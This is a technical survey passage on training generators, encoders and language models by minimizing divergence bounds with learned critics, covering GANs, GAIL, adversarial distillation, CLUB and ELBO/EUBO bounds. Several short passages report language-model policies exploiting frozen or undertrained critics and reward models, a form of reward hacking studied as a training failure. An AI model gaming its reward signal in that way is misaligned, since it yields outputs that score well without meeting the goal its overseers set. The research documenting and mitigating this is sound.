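| Critic | 8.53 | 8.28 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 7.79 | 3.90 |

The critic-trained generator's pictures had the best Inception Score, but it assigned real photographs a far lower density. The first two rows differ by 4.99 bits per dimension, and KL(P‖Q) differs by the same amount because it equals the average negative log-density up to a constant. Each photograph has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 10,600 nats per photograph. A model that gave all 256 values of every pixel the same probability would need 8 bits per dimension, which by this measure is better than the critic-trained generator.

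During adversarial training, the critic's loss fell and the pictures improved, while the density the generator assigned to real photographs mostly kept getting worse. Training and validation photographs had about the same density, which suggests that the generator hadn't simply memorized its training set. The second column shows that a fitted density can be misleading. The first two generators have almost the same fitted density even though their exact densities differ, and the combined training ranks first by fitted density but second by exact density.

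The same architecture learned a good density when trained by maximum likelihood, so the generator had enough capacity. But the experiment doesn't measure the gap in the critic's own bound, because the critic estimated a Wasserstein distance. That distance can shrink while the KL divergence grows, for example when the generator's images lie on a thin surface close to the real ones.

*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka et al., 2017) reports a similar comparison on small pictures of faces. After maximum-likelihood training, the deepest generator needed 4.27 bits per dimension for held-out faces and 4.35 for its own samples. After training against a Wasserstein critic, it needed −1.12 bits per dimension for its own samples, which is possible because a density can exceed 1. For held-out faces, it needed more than the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform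 model. All 19,867 of these faces had a low density, so a few outliers can't explain the average.

Running the generator backwards on held-out faces recovers the noise that would produce each one. If the generator matched the data, this noise would follow a standard normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, in every coordinate. For the first two coordinates, the standard deviations were 1.06 and 1.03 after maximum-likelihood training, but 3.95 and 8.96 after adversarial training.

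These measurements suggest that a much better critic existed, one that computes the generator's density at each picture and outputs "fake" when the density is high. Real faces have very low density, while generated faces have very high density on average. Unless many generated faces are far from that average, this critic would separate the two almost perfectly, so the JS divergence must be close to its maximum, log 2. Danihelka and colleagues suspect that the training critic was too weak to recognize the excessive correlation between pixels. They also got near-infinite negative log-densities with the original GAN objective, so the problem isn't specific to Wasserstein critics. But the densities don't show whether the critic class was too small or training failed to find a good critic within it.

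Danihelka and colleagues also trained an independent critic on validation faces and generated faces. It had the same architecture and weight limits as the training critic, but the generator never received its gradients. Among the generators trained by maximum likelihood, the independent critic correctly ranked the deepest as closest to the data. Among the adversarially trained ones, it gave the shallowest and the deepest about the same distance. Danihelka and colleagues report that the choice of training critic strongly influenced how well a generator performed.

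By the independent critic's estimate, generated faces were also closer to the training set than to the test set, which is a sign of overfitting. The exact densities did not show this because they were equally bad for training and validation faces. But they did reveal the training critic's weakness with correlated pixels, which another critic of the same architecture may well share, so both measures are useful.

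### Counting repeated faces

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test that needs neither a density nor a critic. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of roughly √N of them is quite likely to contain a duplicate, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. So if samples of s pictures often contain duplicates, the generator probably has about s² distinct outputs. The test is meant to find generators that, according to theory, a limited critic can't detect.

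*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) lists results for models trained on 200,000 faces. A standard convolutional GAN had about 0.8 times as many distinct outputs as the training set had pictures, or 160,000. A mixture of such GANs did no better. ALI, a model that also learns to map pictures back to noise, had 5 times as many, or a million. These figures correspond to duplicates in samples of 400 and 1,000 faces. (Another review, *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), gives 640,000 instead of 160,000 for the lower figure and agrees on the million.)

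Arora and Zhang point out that the test isn't definitive. If a generator produces one face 10% of the time and otherwise chooses from an enormous number of faces, a sample of 20 contains that face at least twice with probability 0.61. The test would then greatly underestimate the number of distinct outputs, though they note that such an imbalance is also a fault. The estimate also depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as duplicates. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* treated two faces as duplicates when the distance between their features in a face-recognition network was below a threshold.

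The counts fit the theory of limited critics, but they don't show that a limited critic was the cause. The common GAN loss penalizes missing categories only lightly even when the critic is optimal, and cycling can also make a generator produce few distinct faces. The test also doesn't measure divergence, because a generator that produced billions of distinct but unrealistic faces would pass.

### A new critic as an evaluation score

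*PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025) turned the newly trained critic into a standard score for models that generate graphs, such as networks or molecules. A function called a descriptor converts each graph into a list of numbers, such as the number of edges at each node or how often certain small patterns occur. A classifier then learns to tell real graphs from generated ones using one descriptor at a time.

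The method splits the graphs into two halves. Cross-validation on the first half selects the descriptor that best separates real from generated graphs. The classifier is then trained again on that half, and its bound on JS is computed from the second half. The score is the square root of this bound in bits, so it ranges from 0 to 1, and it is reported multiplied by 100.

The score can depend heavily on the choice of descriptor. One generator of tree-like "lobster" graphs scored 0.0 with a descriptor based on clustering and 70.6 with one based on small patterns. A score of 70.6 means that JS is at least 0.345 nats. The clustering descriptor is zero for every graph in the comparison, so no classifier could learn anything from it. The bound it gives is loose entirely because of the critic's input, and a larger critic or longer training would not tighten it.

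A low final score is still weak evidence of a close match. The best generator of lobster graphs, DiGress, scored 4.0, but only 91.8% of its graphs were valid, unique and new. If all the others were invalid, a critic based only on validity would give a score of 20.6, about five times as high, because invalid graphs never occur in the real data. Some of the others may be duplicates or copies of training graphs, so the validity-only score could be lower. Krimmel and colleagues found that giving the classifier all descriptors at once tightens the bound, but they recommend selecting one because it shows where a generator's fault lies.

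Across six DiGress models that used between 15 and 90 generation steps, the correlation between the score and the share of valid graphs was 0.99, against 0.71 to 0.83 for five versions of the usual measure, the maximum mean discrepancy. The score seems to track quality well across these models. However, no generator was trained to minimize it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would remain reliable if one were. Choosing the model with the lowest score also minimizes it, but only over a few candidates.

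### Attributes that a new critic recovers

Encoders, like generators, can minimize a critic's bound. For example, an encoder may be trained to hide an attribute, such as the age of a text's author, from a critic trained to predict it. The critic's score is a Barber–Agakov lower bound on the mutual information between the encoder's output and the attribute. Because the encoder can lower this bound without removing the information, a critic that does no better than chance at the end of training doesn't prove that the attribute is gone.

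Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested an adversarially trained encoder by separately training a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. They conclude that adversarial training reduces the leakage of demographic attributes but may not remove it completely, and that the critic's score during training "*cannot be trusted*". They recommend checking that score with a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

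Even modest accuracy by an attacker can prove that information remains. Suppose the attribute takes two equally common values and the attacker is right 60% of the time for each value. The encoder's output then carries at least log 2 − h(0.6), or 0.020 nats, of information about the attribute, where h(a) = −a log a − (1−a) log(1−a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a.

Elazar and Goldberg also varied the critic's capacity and weight and tried several critics at once. These changes could improve the results, but no method was best in every case. A larger critic can represent more functions and may also learn faster, so if extra capacity helps, we can't tell whether the first critic's function class was too small or it had too little training. The attacker is also easier to train than the critic, because the encoder stays fixed while the attacker trains.

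### Policies that imitate an expert

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to behave like an expert from recordings of the expert's states and actions. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. The critic outputs D(s,a), the probability that a state and action came from the expert, and the agent's policy receives the reward

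$$r(s,a)=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

The policy is a minimizer, like a GAN's generator, even though reinforcement learning maximizes this reward. Raising the reward lowers the average of log(1−D), which is the only part of the GAN score that the policy affects. This differs from the skill-discovery methods in which a policy raises a bound.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the general version, in which the reward can be any function of the critic's log-odds, and the choice of function determines the divergence. With an optimal critic, if the reward is the log-odds themselves, the average reward is minus the KL divergence from policy to expert. With GAIL's reward, the average reward is log 2 minus the KL divergence from the policy to the equal mixture of policy and expert.

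GAIL's reward, like the original GAN loss, is unbounded as D approaches 1, so a small error in a confident critic can dominate the policy's update. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) links this problem to unstable training. One published remedy limits these extreme rewards.

The critic can also rely on differences that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the expert's recordings come from a brighter camera than the agent's. A critic that measures only brightness separates the two perfectly, whatever the agent does. Its bound on JS is then tight, because the true divergence between the two sets of recordings is log 2. But the reward is the same for every action, so the agent learns nothing about the task. A better estimate of the divergence wouldn't help, because the divergence includes a difference that the agent isn't meant to correct.

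In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe the same risk for language models that imitate human writing. A critic that receives raw text can use any statistical difference, such as length, word choice or formatting. They therefore give the critic only selected features. For stories, it receives short descriptions written by another model, and for program repairs, it receives the code without the reasoning that led to it. The language model's reward is the critic's output D if the answer passes a separate check, and zero otherwise.

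They argue that this reward minimizes the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, because the average reward under an optimal critic falls as that divergence rises. But the policy's update treats the critic's output as fixed, so, leaving aside the separate check, it follows the gradient of a different divergence, the KL from the human distribution to an equal mixture of the human and model distributions. Both divergences are zero only when the human and model distributions match, so minimizing either one has the same target.

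One of their comparisons shows that a critic can miss errors that the model is able to learn to avoid. The model was trained to repair faulty Python programs, using 22,000 human repairs, and tested on 500 programs. When it received only the critic's reward, it learned to make small edits, as people do, but its repairs didn't become more accurate. Adding the test results to the reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits small.

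The tests serve as an independent critic. If every human repair passes and the critic-only model's repairs pass about half the time, that difference alone implies a JS divergence of at least 0.216 nats. The trained critic received the problem, the faulty program and the repair, which is enough information to judge correctness. The experiment doesn't show whether the critic was unable to learn to judge correctness, or whether easier features already separated human repairs from the model's, so that learning it would have helped little.

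Damani and colleagues also compared models on stories. A judge, GPT-5.5, chose between a model's story and a human one. With their method, the model's share of wins rose from 2% to 22%. Such a judge is also a critic, because it guesses which story in a pair is human. If it is right with probability a, whichever order the stories come in, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P\otimes Q,\;Q\otimes P)\;\ge\;\log 2-h(a).$$

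The left side is the JS divergence between story pairs ordered human–model and pairs ordered model–human. It is zero only if the two kinds of story have the same distribution. The judge's accuracy in picking the human story fell from 98% to 78%, so the lower bound on this divergence fell from 0.595 to 0.166 nats. The lower bound's fall alone doesn't prove that the divergence shrank, because the judge may be a poor critic for the new stories. As further evidence, the method stayed closer to human writing on 15 features, such as tone, genre and pacing, than training on the judge's preference alone did.

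### Language models that imitate a teacher

Companies often offer a language model only through an interface that returns text. Someone training a smaller "student" model to imitate such a "teacher" can't compute the teacher's probabilities, so they can't use the usual likelihood-based divergences. The simplest alternative is to train the student directly on the teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead used a critic, in a method they called generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

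For each prompt, the critic gives one score to the teacher's answer y and another to the student's answer y′. It minimizes

$$\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(T(y)-T(y')\big)\big],$$

where T is the critic's score. This is the log loss of a classifier that guesses which answer in a pair came from the teacher. By the same argument as for the judge, log 2 − ℓ is a lower bound on the JS divergence between the two orders of the pair. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score is the logarithm of the density ratio between teacher and student, plus a constant for each prompt. This critic makes the bound tight. The student raises the scores of its own answers by reinforcement learning, which lowers the bound.

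Chi and colleagues compared a frozen critic with one that kept training. For the frozen version, they first trained a student on the teacher's answers, then trained a critic on that student's output for two passes through the data, and then trained the student against the critic without updating the critic further. After about 300 steps, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), while the teacher's test answers averaged 329. They saw no such collapse over thousands of steps when the critic trained alongside the student.

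This comparison is unusually clear evidence about the cause, because the main difference between the two critics was whether they were updated as the student changed. The frozen critic had trained for more than a few updates, and Chi and colleagues describe no difference in architecture. The student trained against the frozen critic behaved like the generator that finds its best response to a fixed critic, and its answers continued to score highly after they had stopped resembling the teacher's.

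The student with the updated critic didn't match the teacher exactly, though. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The teacher averaged 329 tokens on these prompts.

| Student | Before training | Trained on teacher's answers | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 345 | 320 | 414 |
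| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 329 | 320 | 395 |

All five GAD students wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, although their answers had been close to the teacher's in length before training. Chi and colleagues say that GAD keeps the student's original length distribution, which is roughly right on their other three test sets but not on this one. They chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the table may understate how far lengths drifted during training.

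The main measure of success was GPT-4o's ratings, where the largest student scored 52.1 and its teacher 51.7. A quality rating doesn't measure closeness to the teacher, and a student that scores higher than its teacher must differ from it in some way. Measured by overlap of short word sequences, the student trained directly on the teacher's answers was closer to the teacher than the GAD student was. The extra length may have raised the ratings, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

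In other tests, pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter critic lowered the student's rating from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14-billion-parameter critic made little difference to a 7-billion-parameter student. A small critic class was therefore probably not the main limit. Leaving out the critic's initial training lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's rating from 50.8 to 49.0, about what it was without a critic. This suggests that the main limit was the critic's training, although a larger critic may also have separated the answers so well that it gave the student less useful guidance.

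Other recent work reports similar problems when the critic lags behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that one critic update per policy update leaves the critic undertrained, so the policy can exploit its reward. *Cooper* (2025) reports that updating a reward model during training makes the policy exploit it less, though that model judges whether answers are correct and doesn't estimate a divergence.

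*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a live musical accompaniment system that uses GAIL's reward and trains its critic only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1. A constant critic output of 0.63 would give a reward of 1, while an output of 1/2, which means that the critic can't tell real from generated music, gives 0.69. The policy can therefore gain some reward from a frozen critic before critic training resumes.

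### How well the distillation critic can still tell them apart

In Ma and colleagues' own GAD run, the critic scored the teacher's answer above a fresh answer from the current student 89.4% of the time, averaged over 748 updates. If the critic had not memorized the teacher's answers, the formula for pairs implies that the JS divergence between the two orders averaged at least 0.355 nats over the run, out of a possible 0.693. In that case, the student was still easy to distinguish from its teacher for most of the run.

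The critic's accuracy dropped below 50% six times, reaching a low of 41.4%. At those points it ranked the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. A critic below chance has learned a ranking that no longer fits, so the dips don't show that the student had matched the teacher. The measurements came just before each critic update, after the student had changed, so the dips resemble the negative scores that GANs show after a generator step.

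Ma and colleagues tried to smooth these swings by filling half of each critic batch with answers from earlier students. The critic's accuracy then averaged 90.3% and fell below chance once instead of six times. Under three judges, average ratings were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than GAD's. They caution that the accuracy reflects both the critic and the student it is paired with, so the smoother curve doesn't show which of them became more stable. The curves also come from a single run of each method.

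The old answers introduce an error because the critic compares the teacher with a mixture of present and past students. Suppose the teacher and the current student both give answer A 80% of the time, but only half the stored answers are A. The mixture contains A 65% of the time, so the best critic still scores A above B by 0.77. This pushes a student that already matches the teacher to give A more than 80% of the time. In their system, the store holds only about 16 updates' worth of answers, so the error should be small if the student changes slowly.

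Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, also trained GAD students and got weaker results. A student with 3 billion parameters was preferred to reference answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the teacher. A student with 1 billion parameters was rated 42.57 when trained with GAD, slightly below the 43.04 for direct training on the teacher's answers.

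Cui and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's objective. The student samples eight answers per prompt, and its update depends only on how their scores differ. But the critic only has to score the teacher's answer above the student's. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average score of the student's answers, the critic's loss is lowest when all eight scores are equal. In their GAD run, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had very little spread in their scores, and this share barely changed during training. For the 1-billion-parameter student, doubling the number of answers per prompt reduced the share only from 7.98% to 6.83%.

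This result differs from Ma and colleagues' result that the best score is a log density ratio, which normally varies between answers, because the two cover different cases. Cui and colleagues' proof concerns one prompt with one teacher answer and a fixed set of student answers, while Ma and colleagues average over every answer either model could write. If the teacher sometimes wrote the same answer as the student, the critic would have to score that answer higher. Long answers almost never repeat exactly, so a powerful critic can give all of the student's answers the same low score. It then resembles the perfect image critic, which gives the generator no direction for improvement.

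Cui and colleagues' remedy forces the critic to spread its scores within each group and then exaggerates the larger differences. The 3-billion-parameter student's win rate rose from 25.1% to 45.3%. This supports their diagnosis, but with the added spread the critic no longer estimates a density ratio, so its score is less informative about the remaining divergence. Neither Chi and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues froze a finished student and trained new critics of several sizes on it. Doing so would give a firmer lower bound on that divergence and help show whether the training critic was too small or out of date.

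## Ways to make minimization reliable

Lowering an upper bound on a divergence either lowers the divergence or tightens the bound. Let U(θ,φ) be an upper bound with auxiliary parameters φ, and call its excess over the divergence the slack:

$$U(\theta,\varphi)=D(\theta)+\mathrm{slack}(\theta,\varphi),\qquad \mathrm{slack}\ge 0 .$$

The slack cannot shrink below zero, so over a whole training run,

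$$D(\theta_0)-D(\theta_1)\;\ge\;(U_0-U_1)-\mathrm{slack}_0 .$$

The regret argument is also reversed. If a generator minimizes U, its divergence exceeds the best generator's by at most the slack in U at the best generator, and a longer search can't increase that slack. The generator and the auxiliary model both minimize U, so there is no minimax problem. The final value of U is an upper bound on the remaining divergence.

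The difficulty is computing such a bound. A critic needs only samples, but the upper bounds below all need a probability density from somewhere.

### An upper bound on f-divergences

Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, use the fact that a generator makes each output x from a hidden input z. Real data have no such input, so an auxiliary model r(z|x) guesses one for each data point. The divergence between the pairs is then at least the divergence between the outputs alone:

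$$D_f\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x)\big)\;\le\;D_f\big(p(x)\,r(z|x)\,\|\,q(x,z)\big).$$

To derive this, fix x and average the density ratio of the pairs over the inputs that could have produced x:

$$\int q(z|x)\,\frac{p(x)\,r(z|x)}{q(x)\,q(z|x)}\,dz=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

Because f is convex, the average of f over these ratios is at least f of their average, which is f(p(x)/q(x)). Averaging over x from Q gives the inequality. The bound is tight when r(z|x) equals q(z|x), the true distribution of the generator's input given its output.

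In the letter example, the data contain A with probability 0.8 and the generator emits A half the time. Suppose the generator does this by tossing a hidden fair coin and emitting A with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails. An auxiliary model that assigns heads a probability of 0.5 for either letter gives an upper bound of 0.704 nats on KL(P‖Q). One that assigns heads 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B gives 0.237, and the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the true value, 0.193. A poor auxiliary model overestimates the divergence, so it cannot make the generator look better than it is.

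For KL(P‖Q), variational autoencoders already minimize this bound, up to a constant. For other f-divergences, minimizing the bound requires the data density p(x), which is unknown. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the same Gaussian noise to the generator's outputs and to the training examples. The noisy training set then follows a mixture of Gaussians, one per example, whose density can be computed. The noise also gives a density to a generator whose output is a deterministic function of z.

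However, the noise weakens the guarantee, because the method gives an upper bound only on the noisy divergence, which is lower than the original. If the data are always 0 and the generator always outputs 0.1, the KL divergence is infinite, but adding noise with standard deviation 0.2 to both reduces it to 0.125 nats. The noisy divergence is still zero only when the generator's distribution exactly matches the training set, so a generator that copies the training examples reaches zero.

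The method also needs more computation, because the noisy density at a generated point is a sum over the whole training set. Using a small batch inside the logarithm biased the gradient and harmed training on images, so Zhang and colleagues sampled the relevant training examples instead, but their shortcuts brought back some bias. On images, they updated the auxiliary model 20 times per generator update and, to avoid mode collapse, started from a generator trained by likelihood.

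They compared the upper bound with f-GAN training on one small problem, fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. The table gives the true divergence of each fitted Gaussian from the mixture.

| Gaussian | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) | JS (their scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Trained with the lower bound | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Trained with the upper bound | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

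The upper bound gave the better fit each time, and it fell steadily during training while the lower bound went up and down. But the fit for JS was still poor, with a standard deviation of 0.33 compared with 0.60 for the best Gaussian. Either training stopped before the bound reached its minimum, or the bound exceeded the divergence by at least 0.10 at the best Gaussian. The experiments on pictures of digits and faces compared only different divergences, so the evidence for an advantage over adversarial training comes only from this one-dimensional example.

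### The information bottleneck

Some systems need to lower mutual information. The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains an encoder whose output Z should predict a label Y but otherwise contain little information about the input X. The ideal objective is to maximize I(Z;Y) − λI(X;Z), where λ controls how heavily I(X;Z) is penalized.

The first term rises, so the Barber–Agakov lower bound suits it. The second falls and needs an upper bound. Let e(z|x) be the encoder's output distribution for input x, and e(z) its average over all inputs. For any fixed density m(z),

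$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(z|x)\,\|\,m(z))\big]-\mathrm{KL}(e(z)\,\|\,m(z))\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(z|x)\,\|\,m(z))\big].$$

The slack is KL(e(z)‖m(z)), which is zero when m matches the encoder's overall output. With a network q that guesses the label, the training objective becomes

$$\max_{e,q,m}\;\mathbb{E}[\log q(y|z)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(e(z|x)\,\|\,m(z))\big].$$

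Up to the constant H(Y), this objective equals the ideal one minus the gap of the first bound and minus λ times the gap of the second. Both gaps lower the objective, so all the networks can maximize it together. In InfoGAN's objective, the two gaps had opposite signs, and a loose GAN bound improved the generator's objective.

This method requires an encoder whose output density given x can be computed. Usually the encoder outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the program draws Z from it. The bound can also be very loose. Suppose X is a fair bit, which the encoder turns into +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and m is the standard normal density. The bound is then 0.5 nats, while the true information is about 0.34. With +3 and −3, the bound rises to 4.5 nats, although the true information can't exceed 0.693. Using a mixture of two Gaussians for m would remove the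 gap.

If Z depends on an author's age only through the text X, then Z carries no more information about the age than about the text. An upper bound of 0.02 nats on I(X;Z) therefore also limits what any attacker can learn about the age from Z, which one attacker's failure can't guarantee. But it limits information about everything else in the text just as strictly. Training an encoder to remove only the age requires an upper bound on the information Z carries about the age. Computing that bound requires the distribution of Z given the age, or of the age given Z, and usually neither is known.

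### CLUB and the return of the critic's error

Cheng and colleagues proposed CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, in 2020 for problems of this kind. If p(y|x) is the true conditional distribution, then

$$I(X;Y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[\log p(y|x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[\log p(y|x)].$$

The first average is over matched pairs and the second is over shuffled pairs. The right side exceeds the mutual information by the average over y of log p(y) − E_X[log p(y|x)]. This difference can't be negative, because p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over x, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

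When p(y|x) is unknown, the method trains a network q(y|x) to predict y and puts it in both places. The difference between the resulting score and the mutual information is then

$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y)\,\|\,q(y|x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,q(y|x))\big].$$

The score is an upper bound only if this is at least zero, so the network's predictions must be closer to the true conditional distribution than to the overall distribution of y.

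Suppose an encoder's output indicates a fair binary attribute correctly 90% of the time, so the mutual information is 0.368 nats. The network assigns some probability to the value the output indicates.

| Network's probability | CLUB score | Barber–Agakov lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| 0.7 | 0.339 | 0.252 |
| 0.8 | 0.555 | 0.331 |
| 0.9 | 0.879 | 0.368 |

A network that has learned nothing scores 0 in both columns. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the supposed upper bound lies below the true value. An encoder that minimizes the CLUB score can therefore move the information into a form the network can't decode, as the adversarial encoder does. For example, it could store the attribute as the parity of two fair bits. A network that is linear in those bits then scores 0, although the information is 0.693 nats.

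CLUB needs an accurate conditional model throughout training, so the model must keep learning as the encoder changes. CLUB is an upper bound when it uses the true conditional distribution, though a loose one unless the variables are independent. If the distribution is learned, the guarantee depends on the model's error, which, like the critic's gap, cannot be measured directly.

### Penalizing answers whose probability is unknown

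The same problem arises with log-likelihoods. A masked diffusion language model starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in varying order. The probability of a finished answer is a sum over all possible orders, and a long answer has too many orders to compute this sum. Developers therefore use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the lower bound on log-likelihood that these models maximize in pretraining.

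In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training should raise the log-likelihood of answers with a positive advantage and lower that of the rest. Raising the ELBO works for the positive-advantage answers, but the model can lower the ELBO of the others by widening the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, without necessarily making those answers less likely.

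Suppose a model generates the two-token answer AA by filling in either position first, with equal probability. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 at every step, AA has probability 0.81, and the ELBO is tight at −0.211. If the model instead gives A a probability of 0.0001 when it fills the first position while both are masked, and nothing else changes, the ELBO drops to −4.76, which would correspond to a probability below 0.01. The true probability falls only to 0.405, because the other order is unaffected.

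Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, short for sandwiched policy gradient, use a different bound for each group. For answers x₁, …, x_g with advantages A₁, …, A_g, they maximize

$$\frac1g\sum_{j=1}^{g}A_j\,B(x_j),\qquad B(x_j)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ELBO}(x_j)&\text{if }A_j\ge 0,\\ \mathrm{EUBO}(x_j)&\text{if }A_j<0,\end{cases}$$

where EUBO is an evidence upper bound. A negative advantage turns the upper bound into a lower one, so the whole sum is a lower bound on the sum with true log-likelihoods, and maximizing it is safe.

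Their upper bound starts from an inequality for hidden steps z and any β ≥ 1:

$$\log p(x)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\left(\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right].$$

To reduce the compute needed to estimate this, they split it into one term per token. With two tokens, each term is (1/β) log((a^β + b^β)/2), where a is the probability of the correct token when the other position is visible and b is its probability when the other position is masked. The larger probability dominates the term, so the model can't get a low score by shrinking only the smaller one. In the example above, the two terms with β = 1 add up to −0.904, the true log-likelihood.

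However, splitting the bound adds a constant to the theorem unless β is at least the number of tokens, and this constant grows without limit as the diffusion steps become finer. Wang and colleagues drop the constant because it doesn't affect the gradient, but without it the expression can fall below the log-likelihood. Suppose the model always writes AA when it starts with the first position, and gives A a probability of zero at both steps of the other order. The true probability of AA is 1/2, but with β = 1 the "upper bound" corresponds to 1/4. They trained on answers of 256 tokens with β between 1 and 2, so the formal guarantee doesn't hold in practice. Estimating the logarithm of an average from two samples lowers the value further in expectation.

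They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, LLaDA, and report beating earlier methods by 3.6 percentage points on school mathematics (GSM8K), 2.6 on competition mathematics (MATH500), 18.4 on the number puzzle Countdown and 27.0 on small Sudokus. Several changes contributed to these gains, so the next table isolates the treatment of penalized answers and gives average accuracy in percent.

| Bound for penalized answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
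|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| EUBO | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Equal mixture of both | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Replacing the lower bound (ELBO) with the upper bound (EUBO) changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.7 points. Penalizing with the wrong bound (the ELBO) was far better than not penalizing. Most of the reported gain on Countdown came from other changes, since the ELBO version already averaged 67.1, compared with 48.2 for UniGRPO, an earlier method that also uses the ELBO. Masking tokens in blocks during training, as the model does during generation, added 23.9 points to the EUBO version.

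The small gain also depends on β, which Wang and colleagues chose by test accuracy. On Sudoku, the EUBO version scored 86.1 with β = 1 but 37.7 with β = 1.5, well below the ELBO version's score. The mixture did best on all four tasks, although it isn't an upper bound even in theory. Wang and colleagues attribute its success partly to less noisy gradients. Using the upper bound for rewarded answers too, which is the reverse mistake, lowered the Countdown score from 69.3 to 48.5 but barely changed the MATH500 score.

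One could also avoid minimization by adding a constant to all rewards so that none is negative, and then using the ELBO throughout. Wang and colleagues tried this with two algorithms, which had accuracies of 25.4 and 31.6 on Countdown.

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, object that a valid bound on the objective doesn't make each update point the right way. The gradients of the bound and of the log-likelihood agree where the bound is tight, as Shannon's result for critics also says, but they can differ once it loosens. Their remedy is to keep the ELBO tight by also maximizing it on answers the model itself has just written. If π_old is the model that wrote them,

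$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\log\pi_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}[\mathrm{gap}_\theta(x)].$$

The first term is highest when the model's distribution stays the same, and the second when the gap is zero, so the ideal step tightens the bound without changing what the model writes. In practice, Jiang and colleagues add this term to every update. When the update uses the ELBO, this adds a constant to every advantage, so answers slightly below average also become more likely. If the term's weight is too large, the constant removes the penalties altogether. Jiang and colleagues report more stable training and higher rewards on language tasks and robot control. The method needs a model that can make its bound tight, and it guarantees the right direction only when the bound is close to tight.

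Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, don't use a likelihood bound. They take the old model's log-probability for filling in a masked answer, add a multiple of the advantage, and train the new model to match the result with a squared-error loss. A penalized answer then has a finite target, so driving its probability towards zero does not improve the training objective. They report accuracy gains of up to 19.6% over earlier ELBO-based methods on planning tasks, but only 0.6% to 5% with LLaDA. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) still uses the ELBO in place of the exact likelihood in large-scale reinforcement learning.

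### Generator objectives built from the density ratio

GAN generators rarely have a computable density, so most fixes for them keep the critic. In their 2016 work on generator objectives, Poole and colleagues use the critic only to estimate the density ratio. The best critic is T\* = f′(p/q), so inverting f′ turns any trained critic into an estimate r̂ of p/q. The generator then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[f_G(\hat r(x))\big],$$

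where f_G can belong to a different divergence from the one that trained the critic. This costs no extra computation, but the guarantee disappears. Poole and colleagues state that with an imperfect critic the value is neither an upper nor a lower bound. In the letter example, KL(Q‖P) is 0.223 nats. Estimated ratios of 1.6 for A and 0.1 for B give 0.916, while 1.6 and 1 give −0.235.

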